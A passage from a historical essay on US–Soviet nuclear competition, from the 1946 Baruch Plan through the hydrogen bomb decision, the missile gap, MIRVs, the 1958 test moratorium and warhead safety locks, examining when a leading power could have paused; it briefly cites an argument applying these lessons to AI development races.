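People still disagree about whether the offer was serious. The plan would eventually have ended the American monopoly and put American plants under foreign supervision, which supports the view that it was. But the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. Truman told Baruch that July not to throw away "our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm. A more modest deal limiting each side's bombs was "never seriously considered", according to a review in The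 New York Review of Books.

The offer was probably sincere, but it would have let the United States keep its whole lead until the danger from its rival had passed. Stalin had put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a Soviet bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and had little reason to accept inferiority during the transition. The talks did not reduce the American stockpile or delay the American bomb programme.

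American officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most atomic scientists had expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years from the end of the war to build a bomb. He adds that many officials had forgotten this estimate or never known it, and thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward. The first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the Trinity test.

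### The advisers who said no

The Soviet test gave supporters of the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, an opportunity to push for it. Lewis Strauss was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. On 5 October, he called for an effort comparable to the wartime atomic bomb project. "That is the way to stay ahead," he told his colleagues. The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to go ahead.

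The General Advisory Committee (1949) met for two days at the end of October, with Oppenheimer as chairman and eight of its nine members present. It supported developing some nuclear weapons, and advised the commission to study how to produce more bomb material, to develop atomic weapons for the battlefield and to continue work on "boosters", atomic bombs that use a little fusion fuel to explode more efficiently.

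The Super was different because its power had no natural limit. An atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and making the Super more powerful would only take more deuterium, which was cheap. The committee expected a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. It thought the problem was hard because only a full test could show whether a design worked, but it gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years.

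Nobody at the meeting supported a crash programme. The members disagreed only about whether to renounce the weapon unconditionally.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others | Fermi and I. I. Rabi |
| Recommendation | Never build the Super, whatever Moscow does | Declare it wrong to start, and invite other nations to pledge not to build it |
| Main objection | It could become "a weapon of genocide" | It is "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" |
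| If the Soviet Union builds one | The American stock of atomic bombs could retaliate with comparable effect | Air sampling and similar methods would probably detect a test, and the atomic stockpile would be enough to retaliate |

Both groups were proposing to give up part of the American lead. They thought the United States was so far ahead in atomic bombs that it could let a rival build the hydrogen bomb first. The majority also feared that radioactivity from a few hydrogen bombs could affect the whole world, and hoped that an American refusal to build them would set an example.

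This hope was the weakest part of the majority's case. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for expecting the Soviet Union to follow. Acheson, who was secretary of state during the debate, talked to both men and could not understand why they expected it. The minority's proposal did not depend on the Soviet Union following an American example, because a hydrogen bomb needed testing and other countries could detect a test from outside Soviet territory.

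### Seven minutes in January

The five commissioners split three to two against the weapon. They told Truman in a report, reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not settle the question themselves. Truman asked for advice from Acheson, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson and Lilienthal, who now chaired the commission.

The hydrogen bomb's supporters worked harder than its opponents. Senator Brien McMahon sent the president a 5,000-word case for it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that a Soviet monopoly would be "intolerable" and that American restraint would not prevent one. The advisory committee's members, who had promised to keep the matter secret, did little to press their case against it. George Kennan, the State Department's leading planner, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had, although the committee's case depended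 on that number.

Truman met three advisers for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. By one official's account, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when they all nodded, he said, "we have no choice". That day he announced that work on the bomb would continue, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Truman asked what the Soviet Union could do, but not how long the United States could safely wait or how it would learn of a Soviet test. Bundy thinks Truman made the right choice between the two options he saw, a crash programme and unilateral renunciation. But nobody presented him with an agreement by both countries not to test, which Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing. Bundy blames this omission on secrecy, narrow staff work and the hostility between the two camps, though he doesn't claim that Stalin would have accepted such an agreement.

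### The proposal to postpone the first test

The bomb Truman had ordered had no workable design until early 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way for a small atomic explosion to compress and ignite a large amount of fusion fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission scheduled the first full-scale test, called Mike, for 1 November 1952 at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific. The device was the size of a house and no aircraft could carry it, so the test would prove the principle without giving the armed forces a weapon.

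That spring, Acheson had appointed a panel to advise him on disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) lists its members: Oppenheimer; Vannevar Bush, the wartime research chief; Allen Dulles, the deputy head of the CIA; Joseph Johnson, the head of the Carnegie Endowment; and John Dickey, the president of Dartmouth College. Bundy was the panel's secretary. Acheson had asked for long-term ideas, but the panel also tried to stop the test.

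It proposed that the United States postpone Mike and seek an agreement with Moscow to ban all thermonuclear tests, meaning tests of weapons that use fusion. The argument went as follows:

1. Neither country could develop a hydrogen bomb it trusted without a full-scale test.
2. Each country could detect such a test by the other from a distance, so the agreement would not require inspectors in the Soviet Union, which Moscow had always refused.
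3. If the Soviet Union broke the agreement, the Americans would find out immediately and could carry out their own test.
4. Once either side had tested successfully, the other would want the same knowledge, so the chance for such an agreement would be gone.

The panel concluded that the United States would be safer if neither it nor the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb. Bush, the panel's strongest advocate for postponing the test, also thought it wrong to hold it three days before a presidential election and leave a new president with such an important step already taken. In 1954, he testified that going ahead had been a grave error, because he had thought a test ban was the only kind of agreement possible with Moscow at the time.

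A postponement would have been easier to reverse than the renunciation of 1949, because theoretical work could have continued and the test device would still have existed. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, restraint can last only if a firm can quickly detect its rival's secret progress. The panel had found an activity that both governments could detect within days or weeks.

The proposal found no support in Washington. Acheson and the military leaders wanted the strategic and political power they expected from the bomb. Henry Smyth, who had opposed the weapon as a commissioner in 1949, was now suggesting ways to exploit the test's psychological effect. Robert Lovett, the defence secretary, wanted the government to drop the idea and destroy any papers about it. Bush took his case as far as Acheson, who thought the programme had too much momentum to stop, and nobody put the proposal to Truman.

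Officials also doubted that they had a lead that would let them slow down. Teller wrote in August 1952 that the Russians might well be much further along, though he had seen no sign that they had a working weapon. Even after Mike succeeded, Strauss denied "that we enjoy any lead time", citing Soviet espionage and captured German physicists. American officials made a similar mistake about the missile gap later in the decade.

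There was also a diplomatic objection to postponing Mike. According to minutes that the CIA later released, a guest told the panel in June that "events are more important than proposals". The guest thought Soviet leaders would bargain only if they concluded from Western strength and the facts of physics that arms control was in their own interest. An official who held this view could see testing Mike as a better way to start negotiations than postponing it.

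Truman considered a delay to keep the test out of the election campaign, not to help arms control. Galison and Bernstein write that he tried to move the test to just after the election, but gave up when the commission's advisers called even a short delay too wasteful. Bundy instead remembers that Truman rejected the suggestion because it would let politics affect national security. In both accounts, the United States did not postpone the test, even by a few days.

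Mike exploded on schedule with the force of 10 megatons, or 10 million tons of TNT. It was roughly a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs.

### Could the United States have waited?

York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice in 1950. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and that the United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs. He based his timetable on the tests both countries actually carried out.

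The Soviet test of 12 August 1953 is central to York's argument. The bomb used some fusion fuel, but York does not count it as a superbomb, his term for a weapon in which a small atomic explosion sets off an arbitrarily large fusion one. Its yield was a few hundred kilotons, equivalent to hundreds of thousands of tons of TNT. The United States had already tested a 500-kiloton atomic bomb called King in November 1952, as a backup for the Super. York therefore thinks the Soviet test would only have brought the Soviet Union level with the United States in the damage a single bomb could do. It would also have alarmed the United States into a crash programme.

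| Event | What happened | York's worst plausible case | York's most probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States starts its crash programme | Early 1950 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955 | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |
| American position in superbombs | 3 years ahead | From 2 months ahead to 5 months behind | Roughly 1 to 3 years ahead |

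York gets April 1956 by starting from August 1953 and adding the time the real American programme took. He thinks the work would probably have gone faster, because the later programme would have had better computers, data from the booster tests and wider political support.

In the most probable case, the Soviet Union takes longer because it has no American success to learn from. The Mike test showed that a far more powerful design existed, and its fallout may have contained clues to how it worked. York thinks Soviet scientists would have needed some extra years without this evidence.

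Even in the worst case, a gap of a few months would have mattered little. York points out that building a large stock of weapons usually takes years after a first test, and that the United States had more production capacity. By the end of 1955, the United States had about 2,400 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had perhaps 200. On these assumptions, the United States could have given up its entire three-year lead in superbombs and still been ahead in nuclear weapons overall.

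### The Soviet side

Soviet evidence shows that Truman did not start the race by himself. The physicist Andrei Sakharov joined a Soviet group studying the hydrogen bomb in 1948. That autumn, a year before the American advisers met, he proposed a bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, the design used in the Soviet test of August 1953. The Soviet government had been funding the research for years when it ordered the construction of a hydrogen bomb in February 1950, a few weeks after Truman's announcement.

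Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have persuaded Stalin and Beria to stop, and that they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he is right, the majority of the advisory committee was wrong to hope that an American example would work. His judgment counts less strongly against the postponement proposal, because that proposal offered a mutual ban and Stalin died four months after Mike exploded.

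It does not refute York, who had already assumed that the Soviet Union would go ahead. To show that waiting would have been dangerous, a critic would need evidence that Soviet scientists could have built a true superbomb at least as early without the American tests.

The evidence is mixed on whether Mike's fallout gave the Soviets the design. Research on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists website (2025) suggests that the fallout may well have revealed the essential secret, the strong compression of the fusion fuel. British scientists did learn it from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, using samples from the United States. But Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague gathered fresh snow to look for traces of Mike, and a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Yuli Khariton, the head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, denied that fallout had given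 away the design.

In the spring of 1954, soon after a new series of American tests, Soviet physicists turned to compression by radiation, the principle behind the American design. They may have needed to know only that very large hydrogen bombs were possible. If so, this supports York's most probable case and the Franck committee's view that a rival moves more slowly while it has to guess.

Bundy accepts York's technical argument, but thinks that no president could have survived the political damage if he had renounced the weapon and the Soviet Union had then appeared to make a breakthrough. The comparison was secret, so voters would not have known that the Soviet test of August 1953 was smaller than King, and a president would have found it hard to rely on the American lead.

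York also had the advantage of hindsight, since nobody in Washington could know in 1950 that the Soviet Union would not test a two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955. The advisory committee was more accurate about American security than about Soviet restraint, and its argument that the atomic stockpile would be enough to retaliate did not depend on knowing that date.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. The test, called Bravo, took place at Bikini and was the first in the Castle series. The bomb exploded with a force of about 15 megatons, while its designers had expected about 6.

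The error came from the fuel. Mike had used liquid deuterium, which needs heavy refrigeration equipment. Bravo used a solid compound of deuterium and lithium. Lithium comes in two forms, and the designers had counted on the lighter one, lithium-6, to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They assumed that the heavier lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. In the explosion, fast neutrons also split the lithium-7, which released extra tritium and made the bomb far more powerful.

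Radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls to the east. American forces evacuated more than 200 Marshall Islanders, but the people of Rongelap had lived in the fallout for about two days by then. The ash also fell on 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was outside the official danger zone. They developed radiation sickness, and one of them died that September.

Haste explains only part of this. The designers had started work on Bravo before Mike exploded, and they first tried the new fuel at full scale in an open-air test. A slower programme might have measured how lithium-7 behaves, but it might also have kept the same wrong assumption. The decision to fire that morning is easier to criticise. Forecasters had reported during the night that the winds were becoming less favourable, and the commanders went ahead. Waiting for better winds and enlarging the danger zone would have delayed the test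 by days or weeks, and the Soviet Union did not test its first superbomb until twenty months later.

The protests that followed led President Dwight Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, to seriously consider a moratorium on tests. In May 1954, Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the world might "think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Both men were worried mainly about America's reputation, which the advisory committee had warned about in 1949, although Eisenhower also disliked the idea of a future with "nothing but more and more bombs".

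Strauss, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed any halt, as did the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs. Eisenhower reluctantly gave way on 23 June. The Soviet Union tested its own superbomb in November 1955, and the two countries did not suspend testing until 1958.

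## Missiles and multiple warheads, 1957 to 1975

After the hydrogen bomb, the two sides competed over how to deliver it. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and in the 1950s nobody could shoot one down. The Soviet Union first tested one successfully in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The United States did not have a fully successful ICBM test until November 1958, so it started behind in this one technology. But it had many more long-range bombers, which put it far ahead in nuclear weapons that could reach the other country.

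### The missile gap

Five weeks after Sputnik, a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower a secret study, known as the Gaither Report after the panel's first director. The panel thought the Soviets had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development" and feared that their missiles could soon destroy American bombers on the ground (Security Resources Panel, 1957). It wanted the first American ICBM force to have 600 missiles instead of the planned 80. The report ended with a warning that the next two years were critical.

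Eisenhower raised defence spending slightly but did not adopt the panel's programme, according to the foreword to the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976). Fear of a "missile gap" grew anyway. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961, later said an Air Force estimate had leaked to Senator Stuart Symington and from him to John F. Kennedy, who used it in his 1960 presidential campaign.

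The intelligence agencies disagreed widely about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. The first three rows below show forecasts from 1960, which a CIA official summarised in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The last row shows what the agencies concluded in September 1961.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to fire, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
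| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |

The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, made the highest forecast. McNamara believed it had done so in good faith, since so little was known about Soviet forces.

Spy satellites largely settled the question. In June 1961, the official estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet missiles, according to the military writer John Gresham. Three months later, the *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) made a "sharp downward revision". The Soviets had apparently decided in about 1958 that their first ICBMs were too cumbersome, so they would deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, later remembered the count as four, compared with about 40 American ICBMs.

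The Air Force's intelligence chief still dissented, according to the Office of the Historian's fuller text. He put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers and predicted 250 by mid-1963. One of his reasons was that Moscow must have the missiles to back up such an aggressive foreign policy.

### A thousand Minutemen

McNamara knew about the American lead before the September estimate. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, an interview from the 1980s, he recalled that he and his deputy found a gap in America's favour within three or four weeks of taking office. By his recollection, the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. He told reporters about the gap, thinking the conversation was off the record, and the story was in the newspapers that afternoon.

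The build-up continued, mainly with the Minuteman, an ICBM that could be kept ready to fire in an underground silo. In December 1963, Secretary McNamara told the NATO allies that the number of American warheads on alert had more than doubled in two years (*Remarks by Secretary McNamara*).

Officials disagreed widely about how many Minuteman missiles the country needed. McNamara remembered that the head of the bomber and missile forces wanted 10,000, the Air Force chief 3,000, and the White House adviser Carl Kaysen about 400. McNamara chose 1,000. General Maxwell Taylor, a former Army chief, thought "a few hundred" missiles of any kind would be enough, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power*, describes a Pentagon study that found 200 submarine-launched Polaris missiles would deter a Soviet attack.

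McNamara explained that a missile takes five to seven years to go from order to deployment, so he had to plan for the Soviet force of the late 1960s. He thought Kaysen had planned for the most probable Soviet force, whereas a defence secretary had to plan for the "most probable worst case". He gave the same rule in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, saying that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case" (McNamara, 1967). He also conceded that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal.

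This is a serious argument, because the September estimate did not predict that the Soviet force would stay small. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs and could add 100 to 150 launchers a year from about 1963. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have had between 475 and 725 launchers by mid-1967.

But uncertainty about Soviet plans explains only part of the American total. By 1967, the United States also had 656 missile launchers on submarines, most of them hidden at sea, and about 600 long-range bombers. McNamara calculated that 400 warheads could kill a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, and the American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200. In the WGBH interview, he admitted that he had set the level of damage needed for deterrence far too high and had therefore bought "a much larger force than we needed".

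Politics and the budget explain some of the rest. McNamara remembered constant pressure from Congress to buy more strategic weapons. A budget memo in the National Security Archive shows him rejecting service requests that would have added almost $10 billion over five years, because the extra weapons would destroy few extra targets. Shapley adds that McNamara's own proposal to target Soviet forces instead of cities gave the Air Force an argument for more missiles, since every new Soviet missile was another target. McNamara settled on 1,000 missiles while a general asked for 10,000, so he could see himself as the moderate even though his government had known for years that it was ahead.

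### Was anyone else running?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, draws a warning for AI from this history in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). He argues that the United States twice rushed to build weapons in the mistaken belief that a rival was racing it, first fearing a German bomb that did not exist and then Soviet missiles that Moscow had decided not to build in quantity. Able, well-meaning experts pushed for the rush both times. Belfield thinks the second rush brought the large-scale deployment of ICBMs forward by about five years. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he adds that it led sooner to a president having only minutes to respond to warning of an attack.

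Belfield also blames secrecy. The government restricted the 1961 estimate so tightly that few people who had argued for the build-up could learn that its premise was wrong. He advises AI researchers to find out whether a rival is really racing before they start racing themselves, and to be suspicious when someone tells them the evidence is secret.

One reader of Belfield's essay thought he was judging with hindsight, because after Sputnik the Soviet Union did seem about to dominate in rockets, and a government that wrongly assumed it was safe might have lost everything. Another objected that two cases don't establish a pattern, especially when Belfield mentions underestimates of a rival only in passing, such as American forecasts that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield answered that he had meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to measure how often countries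 misjudge their rivals. He accepted that the early decisions were defensible, but found it striking that the build-up did not stop once the truth was known.

The first objection is convincing for 1957 but much weaker for late 1961. By then, American officials knew the Soviet force was tiny and believed they would detect a major construction programme. They could have ordered a few hundred missiles and kept the option of ordering more, although the long delay between order and deployment made waiting risky. The second objection limits what we can conclude about races in general from the two cases. It does not affect the narrower finding that, in both cases, the leader did not slow down after good news about its rival.

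The United States also used its knowledge of the lead to put pressure on Moscow. In October 1961, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, made clear in a speech that Washington knew the missile gap was false. Belfield suggests that this humiliated the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and helped bring on the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Belfield also treats the largest nuclear test in history, nine days after the speech, as a reply to it. That is less likely, since Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke.

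### The freeze at 1,054

In 1967, the American land-based force reached 1,000 Minutemen and 54 older, larger Titan missiles, and the United States stopped adding launchers. The Soviet Union kept building and passed the American total by about 1970. An arms agreement in 1972 allowed it roughly 1,600 launchers.

Some evidence suggests that safety was a reason for the freeze. In 1962, McNamara advised Kennedy against buying the "first-strike force" that the Air Force wanted, which would be able to destroy so many Soviet weapons that the rest could not do unacceptable damage. He doubted that such a force was possible, and thought the United States should not have one even if it was. When a journalist told him that the Soviets were starting to protect their missiles in hardened sites, he answered, "thank God". He reasoned that a country whose weapons could survive an attack would be less tempted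 to fire them first in a crisis.

Cost and sufficiency mattered at least as much. According to Shapley, strategic forces were taking a third of the defence budget when McNamara decided that the build-up had to stop. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a summary of his views, records that he considered the existing forces more than adequate.

McNamara also did not expect to lose the lead. A press report from the time, *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, says he promised that the country would keep a "substantial" advantage even as Soviet construction sped up. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says that American forecasts in the 1960s underestimated what Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force. McNamara therefore did not knowingly give up an advantage when he stopped buying what he thought the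 country did not need. The freeze was mostly coasting, though a real concern for safety was behind part of it.

Many Americans later took the episode as proof that rivals do not reciprocate restraint. Harold Brown, defence secretary in 1979, told Congress that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The Soviet Union did go well past equality in launchers, which is hard to explain if it only wanted to catch up.

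Still, the freeze was a poor test of whether a rival will reciprocate. The United States did not offer to stop if the Soviet Union stopped, and a country with a few hundred missiles had little reason to stop building when its rival paused at a thousand. McNamara thought the Soviets were reacting to American strength. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he interpreted their new protected silos as insurance against an American first strike. The freeze also limited only the number of launchers, and the United States was about to put several warheads on each missile.

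### Multiple warheads

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, is one of several warheads on a single missile, each with its own target. After the main engines burn out, a small final stage turns and changes speed slightly before it releases each one, so the warheads can land many miles apart. Earlier missiles with several warheads could only scatter them around one target.

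MIRVs make it more advantageous to strike first because one missile can destroy several. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it hits. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to fire all 100 to destroy about 80, which leaves it with none while the other country has 20. If each carries three, the attacker can aim one warhead at every silo by firing only 34 missiles. It still destroys about 80, but has 66 missiles left against the other country's 20. Both countries know this, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first. Missiles on submarines at sea weaken this incentive because an attacker can't find them.

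American officials understood the danger early. In *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a budget memo of November 1965, McNamara held the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles, planned to fit MIRVs, and warned that the Soviet Union would pose a threat if it copied them. A later McNamara memo to Johnson included a new Minuteman with three MIRVs. MIRVs made the limit of 1,000 easier to accept, because the Air Force could cover more targets without more silos.

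The official purpose of multiple warheads was to get through Soviet missile defences, since several warheads are harder to intercept than one. The Soviet Union was building a defensive system around Moscow. In June 1967, McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that if the system grew, the United States would respond with more offensive weapons. Three months later, in the San Francisco speech, he blamed the arms race on this kind of "action-reaction phenomenon". He then announced a limited American defence system directed at China, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records.

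| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1968 | The United States begins flight tests of MIRVs |
| November 1969 | Talks on limiting strategic arms open in Helsinki |
| April 1970 | The Senate votes 72 to 6 for a mutual halt to new strategic weapons |
| June 1970 | The first Minutemen with MIRVs enter service |
| May 1972 | The two countries limit missile defences and missile launchers, but not warheads |
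| 1973 | The Soviet Union tests MIRVs |
| About 1975 | Soviet missiles with MIRVs enter service |

The United States was therefore about five years ahead in both testing and deployment. President Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, five months after the American tests began. Time's *Kissinger*, a profile of his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, reported that the new administration thought it had considerable leeway and would not have to make an irrevocable decision for some months. But each successful test made a ban harder to agree on.

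In 1969, Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing MIRVs. The next April, the Senate passed a broader resolution asking the president to propose that both sides immediately suspend the deployment of all strategic weapons, offensive and defensive. The resolution was not binding, and the first of the Minuteman missiles with MIRVs went into a silo in North Dakota two months later, while American and Soviet negotiators were meeting in Vienna.

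### Could anyone have checked a ban?

The main argument against a ban on multiple warheads was that nobody could verify it. Satellite photographs could show how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. A country could have promised to fit one warhead per missile and secretly fitted three. Detecting this would have required inspectors at the missile sites, and Moscow refused to allow them.

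A ban on flight tests would have been much easier to check. Radars and ships could track warheads as they separated and fell, and generals would not have relied on a complicated new system without many tests. The disarmament panel under Oppenheimer had made the same argument about the hydrogen bomb in 1952. The best time for a test ban was before either side had finished testing, and only the United States could keep that opportunity open.

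Defenders of the programme could cite more than general distrust of the Soviet Union, which had also begun testing a large missile with three warheads in 1968. Some Pentagon officials thought the pattern in which the warheads landed matched the layout of Minuteman silos, which would have made them MIRVs in practice. CIA analysts doubted that the Soviets could aim them separately. Because outsiders could not reliably tell whether a missile's warheads were separately aimed, a treaty would have had to ban all tests with multiple warheads. That would have been possible, but both countries would have had to give up work already under way.

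The formal proposals in the spring of 1970 fell far short of this. The United States offered to ban tests and deployment but insisted on inspections in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment without inspections, but would have allowed tests to continue. The American plan would have stopped Soviet tests after the Americans had done most of theirs, and the Soviet plan would have let Moscow catch up under a ban that nobody could verify. Each side asked the other to accept the greater risk, as with the Baruch Plan in 1946.

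A pause by the United States alone would also have been fairly safe. The Moscow system had only 64 interceptors, too few to stop the hundreds of missiles on American submarines. Soviet MIRVs took about two years to go from testing to service, so the United States would have had time to respond if it had kept its own warheads tested and ready. Nixon's officials could not know that the Soviet Union would not begin those tests until 1973, but they could expect to detect them. The 1972 treaty on missile defences removed most of the original reason for MIRVs, but the United States continued to deploy them.

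In December 1974, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought through the consequences of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970. He still defended the decision to deploy them in his memoirs. He argued that the Soviet Union was adding missiles every year while American launcher numbers were frozen and Congress was cutting programmes, so the United States could not give up its one advantage, in warheads.

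The advantage did not last, because Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, up to ten on the biggest type. By the end of the 1970s, American planners feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of the Minuteman missiles in their silos.

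## Weapons and risks the United States gave up while ahead, 1958 to 1992

The United States pressed on with the hydrogen bomb and multiple-warhead missiles when it could have waited, but at other times in the Cold War it held back. It stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years, put locks on its warheads in Europe, destroyed its biological weapons and withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. These episodes support the idea of a cautious leader better than the Baruch Plan, which never took effect, or the missile freeze of 1967, when the United States was mostly relying on the lead it already had.

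### The test moratorium

By 1957, radioactive strontium from bomb tests was turning up in milk, and people around the world were calling for the tests to stop. That October, the physicist I. I. Rabi, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, gave President Eisenhower a military reason to agree. He argued that American warheads were better than Soviet ones and would stay better for longer if neither country could test. Lewis Strauss, still in charge of the Atomic Energy Commission, disagreed. The president's science advisers sided with Rabi in April 1958. They thought a halt would preserve, for a few years, a technical advantage the United States would otherwise lose.

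Halting nuclear tests makes sense for the leader if a follower learns more from each test. The United States had run roughly twice as many tests as the Soviet Union, so a halt would keep Soviet scientists from learning things the Americans already knew.

The United States and the Soviet Union both tested heavily before they stopped. The Soviet Union announced a halt on 31 March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests and just before the Americans began one. Eisenhower let the American series run, then offered to suspend testing from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. In the seven weeks before that date, the United States set off 37 devices in Nevada. The Soviet Union had resumed testing by then and fired its last two shots in early November.

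The moratorium hindered some safety work. A nuclear weapon contains chemical explosive that must go off all around the core at once. In a crash or a fire, it may go off at a single point. Shortly before the moratorium, designers found that this might start a nuclear explosion in some weapons, and they needed tests to be sure of a remedy. Eisenhower secretly let Los Alamos run 35 experiments, the largest of which released nuclear energy equivalent to less than half a pound of TNT.

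Edward Teller and other opponents of the moratorium warned that the Soviet Union could hide tests in underground caverns, which would muffle the shock. No sign of such cheating has emerged. Instead, the Soviet Union openly resumed testing on 1 September 1961, after preparing in secret while the Geneva talks continued. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. The United States tested underground within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until the following April.

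The Soviet tests ended the United States' lead in the very largest bombs. In 1963, McNamara told the Senate that the Soviet Union was ahead in these bombs, for which American commanders saw little use, and that the United States was still ahead in smaller ones. Andrei Sakharov had warned Khrushchev in July 1961 that new tests would mainly help the Americans. Rabi and Sakharov both favoured a halt, and each believed that the other's country would gain more from testing.

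Eisenhower took a risk in accepting the moratorium, because he could not check for small underground tests. But his advisers had told him that it would protect the American lead. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that the leader in a race will accept a mutual pause that seems to favour it, but weaker evidence that the leader will give up part of its advantage.

### Locks on warheads

In late 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and saw allied fighters standing ready with American nuclear bombs on board. At one base, only a single American sentry with a rifle could have stopped an allied pilot from taking off with a nuclear weapon. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who was on the tour, took the problem to engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action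 links, for the American warheads in Europe.

A permissive action link is a coded switch in the circuit that arms the weapon. It works as follows:

1. While the switch is open, the weapon cannot arm.
2. Senior commanders hold the code and send it with the order to use the weapon.
3. The crew enters the code, which closes the switch. Commanders can split the code between two people so that neither can arm the weapon alone.
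4. Later models shut down after several wrong codes. They also sit so deep inside the weapon that a thief would have to take it apart to get around them.

Many officers disliked the locks because they feared that a switch might jam, or that an attack on headquarters might stop the code from getting through. A lock makes unauthorised use less likely but adds a way for an authorised strike to fail, and the officers were responsible for making sure a strike would work. Kennedy's order applied only to Europe, where the locks also helped Washington keep control over its allies. The Strategic Air Command, which operated the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, did not put locks on its bombers' weapons until the 1970s.

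Even where locks were installed, they may have added little protection. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the command had set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. The Navy resisted locks the longest. In 1990, a submarine crew still did not need a code from outside to launch its missiles, though it did need an outside order.

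### How long safer warheads took

Accidents were a separate danger. American bombers, each carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Chemical explosive in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The Strategic Air Command stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air after the second crash, so this was a forced pause.

The Pentagon also set numerical safety standards in 1968. The chance of an unintended nuclear explosion in an accident had to be below one in a million, as did the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT if the chemical explosive went off at a single point.

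In 1972, Sandia developed a way to meet the first standard by putting the parts that set off the warhead behind a barrier against stray electricity. The barrier has two openings, each with a switch called a strong link. One strong link closes only when it receives a coded signal from the operator. The other closes only when the weapon senses the motion of its expected flight. If each fails in fewer than one accident in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail in fewer than one in a million. A very hot fire could destroy both at once, so the engineers added a weak link, a part the warhead needs to detonate, which burns out before the strong links do.

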